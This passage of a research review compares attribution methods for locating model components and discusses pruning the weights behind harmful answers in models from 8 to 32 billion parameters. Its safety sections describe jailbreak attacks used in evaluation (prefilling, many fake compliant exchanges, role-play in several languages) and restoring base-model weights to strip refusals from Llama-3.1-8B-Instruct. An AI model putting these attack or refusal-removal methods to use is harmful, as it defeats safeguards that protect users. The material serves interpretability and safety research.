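Zhang and Wang compared their correction with AtP\* on a different set of 20 prompts for the same model. The typical error for attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with their correction. For neurons, measured before the activation function, the errors were 35.2%, 33.8% and 11.7%. They had to write their own version of AtP\* from the description in its paper, and they describe its gradient-blocking step differently from the original, so this may not be a fair test of AtP\*.

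### Whether accuracy falls with model size

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It still multiplies that coefficient by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations, whereas the relevance scores used for toxicity in OPT-125M involve no corrupted input.

The difference is easiest to see with GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs. Its slope is close to zero at an input of −0.75. If patching raises the input from −0.75 to 1.25, the output rises by 1.29. Attribution patching multiplies the change in input, 2, by the slope and predicts a rise of 0.002. Relevance patching (RelP) instead multiplies it by the ratio of output to input at −0.75, which is 0.23, and predicts 0.45. This is still much too low, but it is large enough that the neuron no longer seems irrelevant.

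Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. "AtP" is ordinary attribution patching.

| Model | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
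| GPT-2 Large | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

Attribution patching is less accurate for attention in the largest model of each family than in the smallest, and it is unreliable for MLPs even in GPT-2 Small. RelP fixes most of the MLP problem in models of up to two billion parameters, but in Qwen2-7B its correlations are only 0.55 to 0.62.

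Some MLP estimates for GPT-2 Large may be accurate despite the correlation of 0.01, because a few extreme scores can dominate a correlation. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the estimate is especially poor for the first MLP.

Zhang and Wang found no such decline for individual heads. The error in the next table is the average over the five heads with the largest true effects, expressed as a share of the range of true effects. The last two columns show how many of the ten most important heads were also in attribution patching's top ten. Factual recall means completing sentences about known facts.

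| Model | Error, IOI | Error, factual recall | Top ten found, IOI | Top ten found, factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18% | no figure | 93% | no figure |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 69% | 70% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | 42% | no figure | no figure |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 52% | 88% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 53% | 86% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | no figure | 61% | no figure | no figure |

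The IOI error is almost the same in Llama-3.1-8B as in GPT-2 Small, which is about sixty times smaller. The error depends far more on the task than on model size. In Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching finds more than eight of the top ten heads for IOI but only four for factual recall. The corruption also differed between the tasks. IOI used a name swap, while factual recall used a random token, which may disturb the model more.

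Some of the error on factual recall may come from a slight difference between what the estimates and the exact tests measured. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should recover the exact effect with enough steps, but it still left an error of 41% in Gemma-2-2B. The second-order correction with five steps left the same error, so curvature is probably not the main cause of what remains.

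The number of layers does not explain the errors either. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and an attention correlation of 0.94, while Qwen2-7B has 28 layers and a correlation of 0.40. The pattern across layers also differs between models. In GPT-2 Small, the curvature changes fastest in the first layer and becomes steadier towards the last, while in Gemma-2-2B it is roughly level throughout. In Pythia-410M, the largest IOI errors are in layers 11 to 15, where the important heads are.

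Error therefore does not grow steadily with size or depth, although Qwen2-7B shows that it can be severe in a larger model. The two studies are hard to reconcile fully because Zhang and Wang scored individual heads, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored attention outputs, MLP outputs and the running total. Zhang and Wang's results within model families are also mixed. The factual error rises from 52% in Gemma-2-2B to 61% in Gemma-2-9B, but the typical error for neurons before the activation function is 35% in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B. After the activation function, the error is only 4% in the smaller Pythia model and 6% in the larger, which makes this the better point to score neurons when searching for biased ones.

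Neither study includes a bias task, so the edge scores that Chandna and colleagues calculated for Llama-2 could be about as good as those for GPT-2 Small or much worse. They found that the selected edges reproduced Llama-2's output less closely, which could mean that the bias is more diffuse or that the ranking is poorer.

### Gradient, relevance and learned-mask methods compared

Some searches, such as DiffMask+, learn which components to keep instead of estimating the effect of each one. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method of this kind and compared it with several gradient, relevance and mask methods on the MIB benchmark, which covers four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B.

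Their method learns one score per component. At each training step, it picks a random number k of components to keep and mixes each component's normal output with its corrupted value according to its score and k. If three components score 2, 0 and −2, they keep 71%, 25% and 4% of their normal output when k is 1, and 96%, 75% and 29% when k is 2. Training adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer at every k. One run therefore ranks the components for circuits of all sizes, whereas older mask methods need a new run for each size.

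Matryoshka Attribution leads this benchmark's public leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry, and it leads for every combination of model and task. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve, and both it and faithfulness can exceed 1. A random ranking would score about 0.25.

That score mostly reflects large circuits, so Arora and colleagues added a measure called compactness, which gives small circuits more weight and depends only on whether the model still prefers the right answer. The standard version of their method scored higher on compactness than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly lower for others. Training more often on small circuits put their method ahead but lowered its score on the original measure. Compactness is more relevant for a developer who wants to find a few components to remove, and the new method's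 advantage is much smaller on that measure.

The comparison also suggests that the weaker gradient methods go wrong mainly on MLPs. They disagreed with Matryoshka Attribution mostly about MLPs and much less about attention heads, while exact patching, a form of LRP and the other mask methods all gave rankings closer to Matryoshka Attribution's. This pattern fits the RelP results for most models. It matters for bias because Prakash and Lee traced gender bias in models of seven and eight billion parameters partly to early MLPs.

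Arora and colleagues then applied Matryoshka Attribution to weights, to find which of the changes between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its base model make it refuse harmful requests. They used a classifier's score for each response as the training signal, so they did not need a single pair of tokens to compare. Restoring the 1% of weights chosen by the method to their base values raised the average harmfulness score on test requests from 2.6 to 84.0. Accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%, and a score for following instructions fell from 74.7 to 71.7. When a gradient method chose the 1%, harmfulness rose only to 59.5 and the instruction-following score fell to 47.5.

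A classifier for toxic text could supply the training signal in the same way, which would avoid one of the main difficulties in tracing toxicity. But 1% of this model is still about 80 million weights. The method also relied on an earlier version of the model without the behaviour. Such a version exists for refusals because developers add them after the main training. A model learns most stereotypes during the main training, so there may be no unbiased version from which to restore the weights.

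### A check before comparing two model sizes

Someone repeating a GPT-2 Small bias study on a larger model can check the scores before concluding that the bias has spread. Suppose the larger model has 1,024 heads and the study uses 200 pairs of prompts. The check would run as follows:

1. Score every head in both models with the same cheap method, using half of the prompts.
2. Patch all 144 heads exactly in GPT-2 Small. In the larger model, patch the top 40 heads and 100 chosen at random from the other 984.
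3. Compare the estimated and exact rankings, and count the random heads whose exact effects would put them in the top ten.
4. Remove the selected heads together and measure the bias on the other half of the prompts.
5. Do the same with 20 random sets of equal size, drawn from the same layers.

Step 2 needs the random heads because patching only the top 40 would reveal heads that the method overrates but not those it misses. If two of the 100 random heads have large effects, about 20 of the 984 probably do. If none does, there could still be nearly 30, because a sample of 100 can miss an effect that occurs in 3% of heads.

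Patching every head is often better than patching a sample. With 100 pairs of prompts, it takes 102,400 short runs in the larger model, compared with 14,000 for the sample. Sampling is more useful for neurons and edges, because a model this size has hundreds of thousands of them or more. The exact results can then help correct the other scores. Zhang and Wang mention a newer method, Guided-AP, that learns the typical errors from a few exact measurements and adjusts the remaining estimates.

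With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| | GPT-2 Small, exact scores | Larger model, estimated scores | Larger model, exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads needed for 80% of the bias | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| Share of all heads | 6.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% |

The exact scores show that the bias is more than twice as concentrated in the larger model as in GPT-2 Small, although the larger model has three times as many heads. The estimated scores suggest instead that the bias is slightly more diffuse in the larger model.

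The random sets in step 5 show whether the selected heads matter more than others. If removing the 30 selected heads lowers the bias by 60%, and removing any of the 20 random sets lowers it by no more than 10%, the result is unlikely to be due to chance or to general disruption of the model. If removing the random sets lowers it by 50%, most of the drop comes from damage that removing almost any 30 heads in those layers would cause.

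## Whether a behaviour can be removed alone in billion-parameter models

A developer who knows which components most affect a behaviour may still know little about what else those components do. Two studies seem to conflict on whether a behaviour can be removed without affecting other abilities. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed much of the ability to give harmful answers from models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, with only a modest loss in most other abilities. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, could not separate the components that matter for mathematical reasoning from those that matter in general. The studies covered different behaviours and model sizes, which probably explains more of the conflict than their methods do.

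### Scoring harmful weights and protecting useful ones

Orgad and colleagues call their method B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning). They start with 412 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. To get a compliant answer to each, they use a copy of the model whose ability to refuse they have disabled. They then calculate the loss, which is lower when the model finds the harmful answer more likely, and score every weight:

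score = weight × gradient of the loss

Setting a weight to zero should change the loss by about minus its score. This is the linear estimate that attribution patching uses, applied to weights. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.10, so removing it should raise the loss by 0.10 and make the harmful answer less likely. A weight of −0.4 with the same gradient scores +0.08, so removing it should make the harmful answer more likely. B-TAP therefore removes only weights with negative scores.

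Many weights that help a model write harmful answers also help it write any other answer. To protect these weights, Orgad and colleagues score every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. This time they ignore the sign of the score, because a large effect in either direction could matter. They keep every weight that ranks high on Alpaca, whatever its score on harmful answers. In this invented example, the protection threshold is 0.05.

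| Weight | Score on harmful answers | Absolute score on benign answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.09 | Kept, because benign answers need it |
| B | −0.10 | 0.01 | Removed |
| C | +0.08 | 0.00 | Kept, because it suppresses harmful answers |

Subtracting one score from the other, as in the search for toxic neurons in OPT-125M, would give 0.21 for A and 0.09 for B, making A the first candidate for removal.

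Orgad and colleagues removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is at least a thousand times fewer than Arora and colleagues restored in the same model to stop it refusing. The candidates for removal in Llama were the top 0.004%, so if both percentages refer to the same total, B-TAP protected at least roughly three quarters of these candidates. Most of the weights that matter most for harmful answers in this model would then also matter for benign ones, and B-TAP removes only the rest. Orgad and colleagues likewise say that the removed weights are necessary for harmful answers but not the whole mechanism.

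### How much harmful output remains

The models normally refuse harmful requests, so Orgad and colleagues had to get past the refusals to see what pruning had changed. One attack, prefilling, starts the model's answer with the first words of a compliant reply. A stricter test prefills the answer and also disables refusals. The StrongREJECT classifier then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance and useful detail.

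| Model | Fall in harmfulness on AdvBench, strict test | Score left on new requests, strict test | Fall after 256 fake exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82% | 0.35 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 95% | 0.13 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 91% | 0.46 | 95% |

The AdvBench results allow a loss of up to five percentage points on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The new requests come from another dataset, HEx-PHI, and the results on them are less favourable. Llama scored 0.67 there before pruning, so its score fell by about half. Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46 after pruning. It scored 0.73 when pruning was limited to the first half of its layers and 0.62 when limited to the second half, so its original score was probably about 0.7 and the fall about a third. The settings may differ slightly between the two datasets, but the high AdvBench percentages clearly don't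 carry over in full to HEx-PHI.

The last column covers an attack that fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Pruning worked well against this attack in the Qwen models but less well in Llama. With 16 fake exchanges, the pruned Llama model scored slightly higher for harmfulness than the original, 0.245 against 0.218. Pruning reduced harmfulness by more than 99% in all three models when the attack combined a role-playing instruction with requests in ten languages.

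Two controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model changed almost nothing. Removing the next-ranked group of harmful weights had a smaller effect than removing the top group, especially in the Qwen models. However, fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the behaviour, so the models had kept most of the underlying knowledge.

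### What the models lost

General ability fell by a few points. The figures below are available for two of the three models. The language tests are mostly multiple-choice questions about reasoning and comprehension.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | Language tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% to 64% | 63% to 58% | 6.8 to 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 69% to 65% | 66% to 62% | 5.2 to 5.6 |

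These averages on general benchmarks do not reflect a much larger loss on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues wrote ordinary requests for financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some questions. The pruned Llama model refused 70% of them, compared with 2% before pruning. Qwen2.5-14B still answered nearly all of them but began 73% of its replies with an apology.

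### One mechanism for several kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of harm share weights. They pruned weights selected using one category, such as malware, and measured the effect on another, such as hate speech, excluding examples that belonged to both. Pruning for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others. The weights selected for different categories also overlapped with each other, but hardly at all with those selected for TriviaQA.

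The shared weights behind harmful answers are a tiny part of the model, but they are spread over many layers. Orgad and colleagues looked for the shortest run of layers in which pruning had the same effect as pruning the whole model. For refusals, five to seven layers were enough. For harmful answers, it took half the layers in Llama, and in the two Qwen models no run of half the layers was enough.

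The refusal layers were also later in the larger model, between 0.63 and 0.73 of relative depth in Qwen2.5-32B, compared with between 0.51 and 0.62 in Qwen2.5-14B. A developer who searched the larger model only at the smaller one's relative depth would have missed them.

### Whether size or safety training makes the behaviour separable

The paper compares Qwen2.5 models of different sizes in an appendix. Harmful answers were inseparable from factual ability at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with significant side effects at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. Orgad and colleagues conclude that separation strengthens with scale, but they measured the trend only with prefilling. A pruned model can still refuse after the prefilled words, so some of the improvement could come from refusals. In the strict test, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 14-billion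 one.

The evidence on safety training includes both tests. The next table shows the largest fall in harmfulness on AdvBench with a loss of no more than five points on TriviaQA.

| Model | Prefilling | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before safety training | 48% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no explicit safety training | 66% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after initial training | 37% | not tested |
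| OLMo-3-7B, after training on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 98% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

OLMo-3's developers released copies from successive stages of training, so the effects of pruning can be compared across stages. Once the model had been trained on example answers, pruning seemed to reduce harmful answers well, but mostly because the model refused more. Most of the reduction held up without refusals only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour acceptable answers over unacceptable ones. Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training gathers the weights behind harmful answers into a more compact and separable set.

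That reading is reasonable, but each later copy has also had more training of every kind. The Qwen2.5 base models, released before instruction training, are a partial exception. With prefilling, pruning lowered their harmfulness by about 93%. Since they already refused 40% or more of the requests, their initial training data probably included some safety examples.

### Importance for mathematical reasoning

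Mishra studied Qwen2.5 instruction models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two DeepSeek models of the same sizes trained to imitate a larger model's step-by-step reasoning. The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mishra scored components by how much mean ablation raised the loss.

The choice of tokens used to compute the loss mattered a great deal. The models usually state the answer while reasoning, so they predict the final answer almost perfectly, and its loss carries little information. At 1.5 billion parameters, pruning attention heads by their effect on the final answer gave accuracy 28 and 32 points lower than pruning by their effect on the reasoning. The results at 7 billion parameters were too variable to show whether the same holds there.

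Mishra then examined the 250,880 MLP neurons of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Removing one neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that Mishra estimated as the smallest measurable change. The rank correlation between scores from two halves of the data was only 0.06 for single neurons and 0.37 for groups of 30. The scores became reasonably consistent for groups of about 100, with a correlation of 0.78.

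### How the effects of neurons can cancel

Mishra attributes the problem to cancellation, where the effect of removing a group of neurons is quite different from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to a total that starts at 0, and the loss is the squared distance between that total and 2.1. Removing either neuron alone lowers the loss by 3.6, but removing both raises it by 0.8.

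| Neurons removed | Total | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.61 | |
| First | 2 | 0.01 | −3.60 |
| Second | 2 | 0.01 | −3.60 |
| Both | 0 | 4.41 | +0.80 |

Removing both neurons makes the model worse because it needs one of them, even though each seems harmful when judged separately and their effects add up to −7.20. Mishra found a similar pattern in 50 groups of 100 neurons. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of the 50, even though the individual effects added up to a negative number in every group. The group effect was typically about a tenth as large as the sum.

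A small measurement error could produce the same pattern. If removing any neuron really raises the loss by 0.000002, but the intact model's loss is measured 0.00002 too high, each neuron appears to lower the loss by 0.000018. The separate effects of a hundred neurons then add up to an apparent drop of 0.0018. Removing all hundred at once includes the error only once, so the loss appears to rise by 0.00018, again a tenth of the sum and in the opposite direction. The assumed effect of 0.000002 is realistic, since removing random sets of 1% to 10% of the neurons raised the loss by about 0.000003 per neuron.

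An error of this kind would also explain why the sum was negative in all 50 groups, whereas random noise would make it negative in about half. Mishra's advice to score neurons in groups holds either way. But the result is weak evidence that the neurons cancel, because the individual effects are too small to measure.

### Reasoning and general importance

To isolate reasoning, Mishra subtracted each component's importance on matched text without reasoning from its importance on reasoning. The resulting ranking of attention heads differed from the ranking without subtraction no more than it varied when Mishra changed the data. Mishra also removed the top-ranked neurons in each list from the model and measured how much the loss on reasoning rose.

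| Share of neurons removed | Ranked by reasoning minus general | Ranked by reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Mishra concludes that someone compressing a model should protect the neurons with the highest plain scores. That follows from the table, but it doesn't show that reasoning can't be removed alone. Any method that avoids generally useful neurons will probably do less damage to the target behaviour too, and the neuron test measures only the loss on reasoning. If, for example, removing the first list had raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.05 and removing the second had raised it by 0.60, the first would be the better way to remove reasoning alone.

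### Why the two studies disagree

The best-supported explanation is that harmful compliance is a narrow behaviour and reasoning is a broad ability. Orgad and colleagues also used B-TAP on factual recall in their three main models, and harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. Since the method and models were the same, the difference must come largely from the behaviour targeted. The comparison is imperfect because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to responses with specific information, and a model that has lost its facts can provide less of it.

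Results for a second narrow behaviour support this explanation. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, for example, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When Orgad and colleagues removed selected weights before the fine-tuning, the models still learned to give the bad advice, but they gave malicious answers to unrelated questions much less often.

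A narrow intervention can still damage other abilities. In Qwen2.5-14B, B-TAP removed the ability to recognise harmful requests and left other abilities mostly intact. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same attempt also damaged factual accuracy and coherence.

Whether a method removes weights or neurons may also matter. Removing a neuron from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also removes all 4,608 weights attached to it, including any that serve another purpose. B-TAP can remove a few of these weights and leave the rest. It doesn't rely on the measured effect of any single weight, but removes tens of thousands together and tests the result, much as Mishra recommends for neurons. Mishra's finding that single neurons have no measurable effect therefore doesn't count against B-TAP.

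The protected set can't be the whole explanation, because B-TAP also protected benign weights in the factual-recall test and still failed to separate the two abilities. Safety training is a more plausible factor, since developers train models to avoid harmful answers but have no reason to train them to avoid arithmetic. If so, the separability of a bias might depend on whether developers trained the model against that particular stereotype. Orgad and colleagues also cite a contrary result, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2026), which looked for safety behaviour in directions in weight space and found no clean separation.

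Model size could also explain some of the disagreement. Mishra's neuron results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5, and Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers at that size either. Using B-TAP on mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-14B would help distinguish the effect of size from the effect of the behaviour.

### Bias and general ability at two sizes

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) used one set of stereotypes to choose neurons, then silenced them and measured bias on a different set of questions, called BBQ. The bias score fell by 85% in Llama-3.1-8B, 26% in OLMo-3-7B and 22% in Gemma-3-4B. The neurons were mostly in the deepest layers.

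Each BBQ question describes two people without enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is the share of answers that name a person, multiplied by how much more often those answers match the stereotype than contradict it. A model that names a person 80% of the time and matches the stereotype in 80% of those answers scores 0.8 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.48, close to Llama's original 0.47. A model that picked answers at random would score zero. Llama's fall to 0.07 could therefore mean less bias or more erratic answers, and only a separate test of general ability could distinguish the two. The study covers just one model size from each family.

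In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large on "us versus them" bias, the tendency to complete "We are so" more positively than "They are so". They ranked edges in both models with EAP and corrupted the top ones, as Chandna and colleagues had done, but added a comparison with random edges. Besides CoLA, they used HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible way to continue a passage.

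| Model | Edges changed | Bias | CoLA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Top 1% | −3.2% | −9.3% | −7.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | Random 1% | −1.6% | −13.0% | −5.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | Top 10% | −14.8% | −2.2% | −9.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | Random 10% | −7.9% | −13.0% | −12.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | Top 1% | −14.8% | −12.3% | −23.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | Random 1% | −5.7% | −15.8% | −29.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | Top 10% | −17.5% | −17.5% | −36.8% |
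| GPT-2 Large | Random 10% | −6.6% | −15.8% | −35.5% |

The top edges affected bias two to three times as much as random ones in both models, so the ranking contains information about bias. Per point of HellaSwag lost, bias falls slightly more in GPT-2 Large than in GPT-2 Small when 1% of edges are changed, but less than a third as much when 10% are changed. GPT-2 Small's HellaSwag score may also have had less room to fall, since guessing among the four options gives 25%.

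Prama and colleagues conclude that the bias edges are entangled with general language ability. But corrupting random edges did about as much damage, so the losses may come from the number of edges corrupted rather than their function. Their case for localisation also has a weakness. In GPT-2 Small, changing the top 5% of edges lowered the measured bias by only 6%, even though those edges hold at least 90% of the total attribution score.

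They also report very large rises in perplexity, which would mean the models could no longer write normal text. Those figures are doubtful because the rises at 5% of edges for GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 and Llama-3 are 24,092.63, 35,092.63 and 47,092.63, and independent measurements would be very unlikely to share their last five digits. The CoLA and HellaSwag results don't have this problem, but they come from models with fewer than a billion parameters. The two Llama models in the study are from different generations and nearly the same size, so they can't extend the comparison.
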